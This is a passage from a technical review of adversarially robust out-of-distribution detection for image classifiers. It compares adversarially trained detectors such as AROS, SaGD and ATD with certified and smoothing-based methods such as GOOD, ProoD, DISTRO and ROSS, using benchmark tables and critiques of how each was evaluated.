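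| ATD | 82.0 → 37.1 | 47.3 → 86.2 |
| RODEO | 75.6 → 37.8 | 42.9 → 81.3 |
| AROS | 88.2 → 80.1 | 39.3 → 45.2 |

AROS far outperforms other detectors under attack. Adding real outliers from Food-101 raises its AUROC under attack only to 81.6%. With CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution data and CIFAR-10 as the outliers, its AUROC falls from 74.3% to 67.0% and its FPR95 rises from 54.2% to 67.8%.

The paper reports an FPR95 of 96.4% and an AUROC of 1.6% for ATOM, but the same scores can't produce both. At that FPR95, the ROC curve is at or above 95% for the last 3.6% of its width, so the AUROC must be at least 3.4%. In another table, the results of ALOE and ATD on two outlier datasets are identical for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which looks like a copying error. Neither problem directly affects AROS's results.

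One of the paper's ablations gives a better reason to doubt AROS's robustness. When Mirzaei and Mathis trained the underlying classifier without attacks, AROS still had an AUROC of 56.7% at 8/255. An attacker can usually make an outlier's features in an ordinary network closely resemble those of an ID image. The later layers would then receive nearly the same input for both and should produce nearly the same score. ATD's AUROC fell to 2.9% with an ordinary feature network. AROS may therefore have kept its 56.7% because PGD had trouble finding harmful changes through the added layers.

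Other results suggest that the attack worked reasonably well. Doubling the budget to 16/255 lowered AROS's AUROC from 80.1% to 70.3%. Attacks transferred from other networks at that budget did less damage, leaving the AUROC above 82%. At 8/255, AutoAttack lowered the AUROC to 78.9%, and an adaptive version of it lowered the AUROC to 76.4%. A more informative test would ignore the final score and move an outlier's features directly towards those of an ID image. The stability theorem can't show whether AROS would withstand this, because it covers only small displacements of the features and doesn't limit how far an attack on the pixels can move them.

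### The sharpness-aware defence

*Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Chang and Chen, August 2025) also uses no outliers in training. Its method, SaGD, trains on ID images altered with Jitter, an attack that adds random noise to its objective and shrinks the perturbation once the label changes. The network maps images into two curved spaces, one spherical and one hyperbolic, and learns to group each class closely. The anomaly score is the nearest-neighbour distance.

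Adversarial training tends to produce weights at which a small change raises the loss steeply. Sharpness-aware minimisation counters this by perturbing the weights as well as the inputs during training. Each step moves the weights a short distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. This favours weights around which the loss stays low. Without sharpness-aware minimisation, average FPR95 on CIFAR-10 rises from 27.7% to 32.4%.

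Li and colleagues averaged their results over six outlier datasets and used five attacks with a budget of 8/255 and ten steps. On CIFAR-10, SaGD's AUROC was 95.8% on unaltered images and averaged 94.6% under attack, while FPR95 rose from 22.5% to 28.7%. The attacks were much weaker than those in the other studies, so these results can't be compared directly with those of other defences, though they look by far the best. ATOM, for example, kept an AUROC of 72.6% under Li and colleagues' version of PGD but only 6.7% in Azizmalayeri and colleagues' test.

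The CIFAR-100 results show more directly that the attacks were not worst-case. SaGD's AUROC rose from 87.3% on unaltered images to 88.1% under PGD, which could not happen under a worst-case attack on the detector's score. This is probably because the attacks, which came from a general toolbox, targeted the classifier's label rather than SaGD's distance score. The results are evidence that SaGD tolerates attacks on the classifier, but they don't establish how it would perform against an attacker who knows about the detector.

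Li and colleagues are at least independent of the other groups. Three of ATD's developers also worked on RODEO, and RODEO and AROS have the same first author, so the comparisons among those three detectors come from people with a stake in the outcome.

### What robustness costs

Robust detectors generally do worse on clean inputs. In the one-class CIFAR-10 test, RODEO has a clean AUROC of 87.4%, while a detector built on CLIP reaches 99.6% but falls to 0.3% under attack. AROS does better on clean images if its feature network is a vision transformer adversarially pretrained on ImageNet. With CIFAR-100 as the outliers, this raises its clean AUROC from 88.2% to 94.3% but lowers its AUROC under attack from 80.1% to 71.6%.

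The classifier can also lose accuracy. ALOE's training at 1/255 lowered accuracy from 94.1% to 93.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 75.3% to 71.6% on CIFAR-100. But it raised accuracy from 7.3% to 56.0% on CIFAR-100 images altered to fool the classifier.

Training also takes much longer, because every PGD step requires another forward and backward pass through the network. At 1/255, ALOE uses two PGD steps before each weight update, and each batch contains two outliers for every ID image, so it needs about nine times the computation of ordinary training. At 8/255, it uses nine PGD steps and needs about 30 times the computation. For AROS, Mirzaei and Mathis report 30 hours on one graphics card for CIFAR-10 and 430 hours for ImageNet.

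Most of the evidence, including all the results above for ALOE, ATD and SaGD, comes from images of 32 by 32 pixels. RODEO's tests on larger images limit perturbations to 2/255 and treat one class at a time as normal. Across 30 ImageNet classes, its AUROC averages 86.1% on unaltered images and 73.5% under attack.

AROS is the only one of these defences that its developers tested on all thousand ImageNet classes. At a perturbation size of 4/255, its AUROC under attack was between 68% and 75% on five outlier datasets, while ATOM, ALOE, ATD and RODEO were all below 22%. Its clean AUROC was only 76% to 85%, so a user would give up a good deal of ordinary detection performance for this robustness. Only AROS's developers have measured its robustness in this setting.

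## Certified bounds and smoothed scores

A certificate is a proof that covers every permitted change to an image, whereas an attack tries only some of them. For a detector based on the MSP, the certificate is an upper limit on the classifier's confidence. Scoring many noisy copies of an image and combining the results can also support such a proof. ROSS, a detector from May 2026, uses this method but has no certificate.

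### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) replaces each number in a network with a range that must contain it. Suppose a unit has inputs of 0.5 and 0.2 and weights of 2 and −1, so its output is 0.8. If each input can change by up to ε = 0.1, the first ranges from 0.4 to 0.6 and the second from 0.1 to 0.3. The output is highest when the first input is at its maximum and the second, which has a negative weight, is at its minimum. That gives 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1. The lowest output is 2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5.

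If this output is the gap between the logits of two classes, the confidence is 69% without an attack. No permitted change can raise it above 1 / (1 + exp(−1.1)), which is about 75%.

For a whole layer with weights W and biases b, the rule is

upper = ReLU(W⁺ · previous upper + W⁻ · previous lower + b)

lower = ReLU(W⁺ · previous lower + W⁻ · previous upper + b)

where W⁺ keeps only the positive weights and W⁻ only the negative ones. The calculation starts from the pixel ranges and goes through the network once.

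The range is exact for a single unit but becomes too wide in deep networks, because IBP treats the units of a layer as if they could vary independently. If two units compute the value above and the next layer subtracts one from the other, the true result is always 0, but IBP gives a range from −0.6 to 0.6.

With more than two classes, the bound uses the largest possible lead u_kl of each class k over each class l:

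confidence ≤ max_k 1 / Σ_l exp(−u_kl)

If no class in a three-class network can lead another by more than 1.1, confidence cannot exceed 1 / (1 + 0.33 + 0.33), or 60%. The 1 in the denominator is e^0, because a class's lead over itself is 0, and each 0.33 is e^-1.1.

### Guaranteed AUROC

Guaranteed AUROC gives each outlier the lowest anomaly score that the bound allows and compares it with the scores of unaltered ID inputs:

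guaranteed AUROC = P(lower bound on S(x_out + δ) > S(x_in))

The five-level detector from earlier sections had an AUROC of 87.8% when an attacker lowered every outlier's score by one level. If someone proved that no permitted change could lower a score further, 87.8% would be the guaranteed AUROC. A looser proof that ruled out only drops of more than two levels would guarantee just 72.5%, even if no attack could lower a score by two levels. The true worst case therefore lies between the guaranteed AUROC and the AUROC under the best known attack.

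A detector with no useful bound has a guaranteed AUROC of 0%, which doesn't show that an attack can reduce its AUROC to 0%. A detector that gives every input the same score has a guaranteed AUROC of 50% if ties count half, since no attack can change its scores. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) also defines a stricter version that gives no credit for ties, under which this constant detector scores 0%.

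These guarantees protect only the OOD side. An attacker who alters ID inputs to cause false alarms is outside the proof.

### GOOD

GOOD, a method by Bitterwolf and colleagues, modifies outlier exposure by training the classifier to keep the IBP upper bound on its confidence low throughout a neighbourhood of each training outlier. Early in training, the bounds can be several orders of magnitude larger than the classification loss, so GOOD penalises log(u²/2 + 1), where u is the largest possible difference between any two class scores.

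Some training outliers resemble ID images so closely that forcing low confidence around them also lowers confidence on ID images. GOOD can therefore apply the worst-case loss only to the outliers with the lowest limits in each batch. GOOD₈₀ applies it to 80% of each batch's outliers, and GOOD₁₀₀ applies it to all of them.

The method worked very well for a classifier of house numbers. With CIFAR-10 images as the outliers and a budget of 0.03 (close to 8/255), GOOD₁₀₀ had a clean AUROC of 99.7% and a guaranteed AUROC of 98.1%. It classified 96.3% of house numbers correctly, compared with 95.5% for an ordinarily trained classifier.

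CIFAR-10 was much harder. The table gives results in percent, with CIFAR-100 images as the outliers and perturbations of up to 0.01, or about 2.6/255. ACET trains on adversarially perturbed outliers but computes no bounds.

| Training | Accuracy | Clean AUROC | AUROC under attack | Guaranteed AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.1 | 84.3 | 13.0 | 0 |
| Outlier exposure | 90.7 | 92.4 | 11.0 | 0 |
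| ACET | 89.3 | 90.7 | 74.5 | 0 |
| GOOD₈₀ | 90.1 | 85.6 | 48.2 | 42.3 |
| GOOD₉₀ | 90.2 | 81.7 | 51.5 | 49.6 |
| GOOD₁₀₀ | 90.1 | 70.0 | 54.7 | 54.2 |

GOOD₈₀'s guaranteed AUROC is higher than outlier exposure's AUROC under attack, but still below the 50% that a constant score would get. GOOD₁₀₀'s guaranteed AUROC is slightly above 50%, but its clean AUROC is 22 points lower than outlier exposure's.

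GOOD is almost as accurate as the same network under ordinary training. But IBP requires a fairly shallow network, and an ordinary ResNet-18 reaches about 95% accuracy, roughly five points more than GOOD. When Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) trained GOOD on CIFAR-100 for *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, the resulting classifiers were less than 25% accurate.

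Meinke and colleagues' retest of GOOD₈₀ also shows why a proof is useful. Their attacks lowered the published network's AUROC on CIFAR-100 to 63.9%, but the 2020 attacks had already lowered it to 48.2%. The 2020 tests also started some attacks from images that had fooled other networks, which may explain the difference. The guaranteed AUROC was almost the same both times, at 42.3% and 42.5%.

### ProoD

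ProoD, Meinke and colleagues' own method, avoids the loss of accuracy by certifying a separate network. This small discriminator has only five layers and estimates the probability q(x) that an input is ID. An ordinary deep classifier supplies class probabilities p_k(x), and ProoD combines the two:

final p_k(x) = q(x) p_k(x) + (1 − q(x)) / K

If q is low, the result is close to uniform however confident the classifier is. Since p_k can never exceed 1, a limit on q also limits the final confidence:

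confidence ≤ 1/K + (1 − 1/K) × max q

With ten classes, if IBP proves that q stays below 0.3 around an outlier, the final confidence there stays below 37%. The classifier can have any architecture because only the discriminator needs a certificate.

The discriminator tends to give low ID probabilities because its training treats ID inputs and attacked outliers as equally common. Meinke and colleagues therefore add a constant to its logit. On CIFAR-10 the constant is 3, which corresponds to assuming about 20 ID inputs per outlier. This improves detection of unaltered outliers but weakens the confidence limits. In the example, q rises from 0.3 to 0.90, and the confidence limit rises from 37% to 91%.

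The next table gives AUROC in percent, again with a budget of 0.01. The last two rows use a classifier of nine kinds of animal from ImageNet.

| ID data | Outliers | Outlier exposure, clean | ProoD, clean | ProoD, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 91.1 | 89.8 | 46.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 97.3 | 98.3 | 53.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 77.4 | 76.6 | 17.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 92.3 | 91.5 | 19.7 |
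| ImageNet animals | Flowers | 96.9 | 96.9 | 57.5 |
| ImageNet animals | Aircraft | 99.7 | 99.8 | 67.4 |

ProoD's accuracy was within 0.2 points of outlier exposure's on all three ID datasets, so the guarantee sacrifices almost no accuracy on unaltered images. The guarantee also extends to larger perturbation budgets than the one used in training. At 8/255, with CIFAR-10 as ID, ProoD's guaranteed AUROC was 39.2% on CIFAR-100 and 46.9% on SVHN.

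In the main tests, the strongest attacks reduced AUROC to within 1.4 points of the guaranteed value, so a tighter proof could raise the guarantee by at most 1.4 points. Loose bounds are therefore not the main reason the guarantees are low. The CIFAR-100 classifier actually ranks most attacked outliers as more normal than in-distribution images.

ProoD is also of little use at the usual threshold, which accepts 95% of ID images. Its guaranteed FPR95, apparently computed with ID as the positive class, was at least 99.9% in every main test. On CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100 outliers, actual attacks raised FPR95 to 99.7%, so the detector would accept almost every attacked outlier.

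ProoD does solve the separate problem that ReLU networks become extremely confident far from the training data. The discriminator's last layer multiplies nonnegative activations by negative weights. Multiplying an image by ever larger factors makes at least one of these activations grow without limit, except in a special case that Meinke and colleagues never encountered. The discriminator's logit therefore falls without limit, so q approaches 0 and the final probabilities approach 1/K.

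### Certificates from random noise

Randomised smoothing replaces a classifier's probabilities with their average over many noisy copies of the image:

G(x) = average of F(x + noise), with noise drawn from N(0, σ²I)

The noisy copies of two slightly different images have largely overlapping distributions, so the images' average scores cannot differ much. If the score is a probability, its average changes by at most √(2/π)/σ, or about 0.80/σ, per unit of ℓ₂ distance, whatever the network's architecture.

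Franco, Korth and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, use this fact to limit a detector's confidence. If p is the average probability of the predicted class and exceeds 1/2, then for every change with an ℓ₂ norm below σΦ⁻¹(p),

confidence ≤ p + 0.80 Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.12, as in their tests, and p = 60%, the limit is 80% within a radius of 0.03. Spread evenly over a CIFAR image, that radius allows a change of only about 0.14/255 per value. When p exceeds about 66%, the limit is above 100% and so excludes nothing.

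DISTRO adds a diffusion model to ProoD to remove noise from images before classification. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution dataset, it had an accuracy of 95.5% and a clean AUROC of 98.7%, averaged over several outlier datasets. Attacks on outliers at a budget of 0.01 lowered its AUROC to 83.2%, compared with 64.2% for ProoD. Random noise in the denoiser can make gradients less useful to an attacker, so some of this improvement may be due to a weaker attack. DISTRO's guaranteed AUROC against such attacks was 59.5%, nearly the same as ProoD's 59.6%, because the guarantee comes from ProoD's discriminator.

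DISTRO also has a "guaranteed" ℓ₂ AUROC of 89.0%, but this is not comparable with the results for GOOD and ProoD because the radius varies from image to image and images with p of 1/2 or less receive a confidence score of 0. An outlier without a certificate therefore counts as easy to detect. This exclusion isn't necessary for the proof, which limits how fast the average can change around every image, so a version with one fixed radius should be possible. ATOM scores highest on the published measure, at 97.2%, although an attack with a budget of 0.01 lowered its AUROC to 44.7%.

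In a second comparison, Franco and colleagues report that ATOM has a guaranteed AUROC of 97.6% against changes of up to 0.01 per pixel value, but an AUROC of 62.8% under attack with the same limit. One of these figures must be wrong, because no attack can lower a detector's AUROC below its guarantee.

Smoothing certificates also take a lot of computation, which *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) calls the method's main weakness. Franco and colleagues used 10,000 noisy copies of each image and accepted a 0.1% chance that a certificate was wrong. A network designed with a known limit on how fast its output can change takes much less computation to certify. According to *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), it needs only one forward pass.

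Newer certificates cover other data and other threats. *Fortifying Time Series* (2026) applies smoothing to anomaly detection in time series. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) limits the false alarms of a detector that keeps updating itself while an attacker controls some of the incoming data. In a test of that guarantee, which covers only false alarms, the attacker moved each outlier's features halfway towards those of a nearby ID example. The average false alarm rate stayed near 5%, as intended, but the share of outliers caught fell from 61.5% to 4.1%.

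### ROSS

ROSS, by Stoica and colleagues, also scores noisy copies, but it works with any existing post-hoc score and needs only 25 copies. Its scores are higher for ID inputs, like the MSP itself. It has five steps:

1. Make 25 copies of the image and add random Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each.
2. Compute the base score, such as the MSP, of every copy.
3. Take the median of these scores, m.
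4. Compute the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the scores from m. A low MAD means that noise barely affects the score.
5. Compare m with a gate g, the fifth percentile of the medians for held-out ID images. If m is below g, it is the final score. Otherwise the final score is g + (m − g)(1 + 0.05/MAD).

Suppose g is 0.70 and two images both have a median of 0.92, but the first has a MAD of 0.02 and the second 0.07. Their final scores are 1.47 and 1.08, so the more stable image looks more normal. An image with a median of 0.60 is below g, so its score stays at 0.60 however stable it is. Without this gate, some far-OOD images would look normal because their confidence is consistently low and the score would reward that stability.

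The gate also limits what the stability bonus can do. An image whose median is above g still scores above g after the bonus, and one whose median is below g stays below. A threshold at g, which accepts about 95% of ID images, therefore accepts the same images with or without the bonus, so a user who allows at most 5% false alarms would gain nothing from it. With GEN as the base score on CIFAR-10, the bonus improved average FPR95 from 53.8% to 45.8%. Since the bonus changes nothing at the threshold g, these figures must use the OOD-positive form of FPR95.

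The idea that outliers are less stable than ID images also fails on other datasets. Using low MAD alone as a sign of ID data gave an average AUROC of 70.5% on CIFAR-10 but only 34.4% on CIFAR-100 and 38.4% on ImageNet, where ID images were usually less stable than outliers. On those two datasets, adding the bonus to the median changed the average AUROC by less than 0.1 points.

Under attack, ROSS does much better than undefended scores. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, when the attacker raises the scores of outliers, ROSS increases the MSP's AUROC from 3.8% to 52.7%, which is close to chance, and FPR95 is still 89.8%. At 4/255, AUROC rises from 25.1% to 70.0%. On CIFAR-100 at 8/255, it rises from 5.7% to 37.5%, which is still worse than guessing.

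The amount of noise determines how much clean performance a user gives up. The table gives ROSS's AUROC in percent on CIFAR-10 with attacked outliers and GEN as the base score.

| Standard deviation of the noise | No attack | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 91.2 | 77.7 | 55.7 | 18.9 |
| 0.05 | 89.6 | 79.3 | 66.7 | 43.9 |
| 0.1 | 84.7 | 78.8 | 71.6 | 54.3 |
| 0.25 | 58.8 | 57.7 | 57.2 | 50.5 |

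With the most noise, attacks barely affect the detector, but it is hardly useful even without an attack. *Adversarially Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection Through Diffusion Model* (2024) describes the same problem in factory inspection, where heavy noise can hide defects. At the standard setting of 0.1, ROSS with the MSP has a clean AUROC of 84.2%, about six points below the plain MSP.

In Stoica and colleagues' test, ROSS took only slightly longer than the MSP, at 11.4 milliseconds per CIFAR-10 image compared with 9.6. A graphics card can process all 25 copies together, but ROSS still requires 25 times as much computation, so the delay could be much longer with large images or a busy card.

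The main tests probably overstate ROSS's robustness, because their attacks targeted the base score of the image without noise. But an appendix describes an adaptive attack that targets ROSS itself by averaging gradients over random noise, and it was weaker than the ordinary attack, leaving AUROC about three points higher. Stoica and colleagues argue that at this noise level an attacker gets more precise gradients from the base score.

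That is plausible, but the evidence is thin. They report the adaptive attack only on CIFAR-10 at 4/255, with a version of ROSS that used five copies. Someone who knows about ROSS can also use the ordinary attack, so a well-designed adaptive attack should do at least as much damage. A better test would start from the ordinary attack's result, average over many more copies and run for longer. They also report in the appendix that attacks without gradient access failed at budgets up to 8/255, but they give no figures. None of the tests altered ID images and outliers together. Doing so would probably push AUROC at 8/255 well below 50%.

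The median score over noisy copies of an input can be certified, but the certificate would not cover ℓ∞ attacks of size 8/255. If 60% of all possible copies with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ score below a threshold, the median stays below it for any change to the input with an ℓ₂ norm under 0.25σ. With σ = 0.1, that limit is 0.025, while an 8/255 attack can reach an ℓ₂ norm of 1.74 on a CIFAR image.

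### What a user can claim

Meinke and colleagues tested one detector that combined a certificate with adversarial training, attaching ProoD's discriminator to an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier with 87.4% accuracy. Attacks that altered CIFAR-100 outliers by up to 0.01 lowered the detector's AUROC from 82.9% to 75.6%, but its guaranteed AUROC was only 14.3%. The true worst-case AUROC for attacks of this size on these outliers could therefore be anywhere from 14.3% to 75.6%.

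Adversarial training alone allows only the second kind of claim, which applies to one trained network and a particular set of attacks. In Meinke and colleagues' tests at 0.01, a published ACET network had an AUROC of 80.5% on attacked CIFAR-100 outliers. They also trained a network with ACET using different outliers and a different architecture, and its AUROC was 4.0%.

ROSS supports the same kind of claim as adversarial training, but a weaker one, because most of the evidence comes from attacks on the base score. It is reasonable to claim that ROSS makes an existing detector harder to fool for an attacker who doesn't know about the smoothing, but it is not yet clear how well it works against an attacker who does.

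A certificate covers all permitted changes to one particular outlier. GOOD and ProoD often had low certified upper limits on confidence around test outliers absent from training, but this is an experimental result and is no more certain to hold for new data than a clean AUROC. If a hospital's classifier gives 99% confidence to an unaltered scan of an unfamiliar disease, the certified limit for that scan must be at least 99%.
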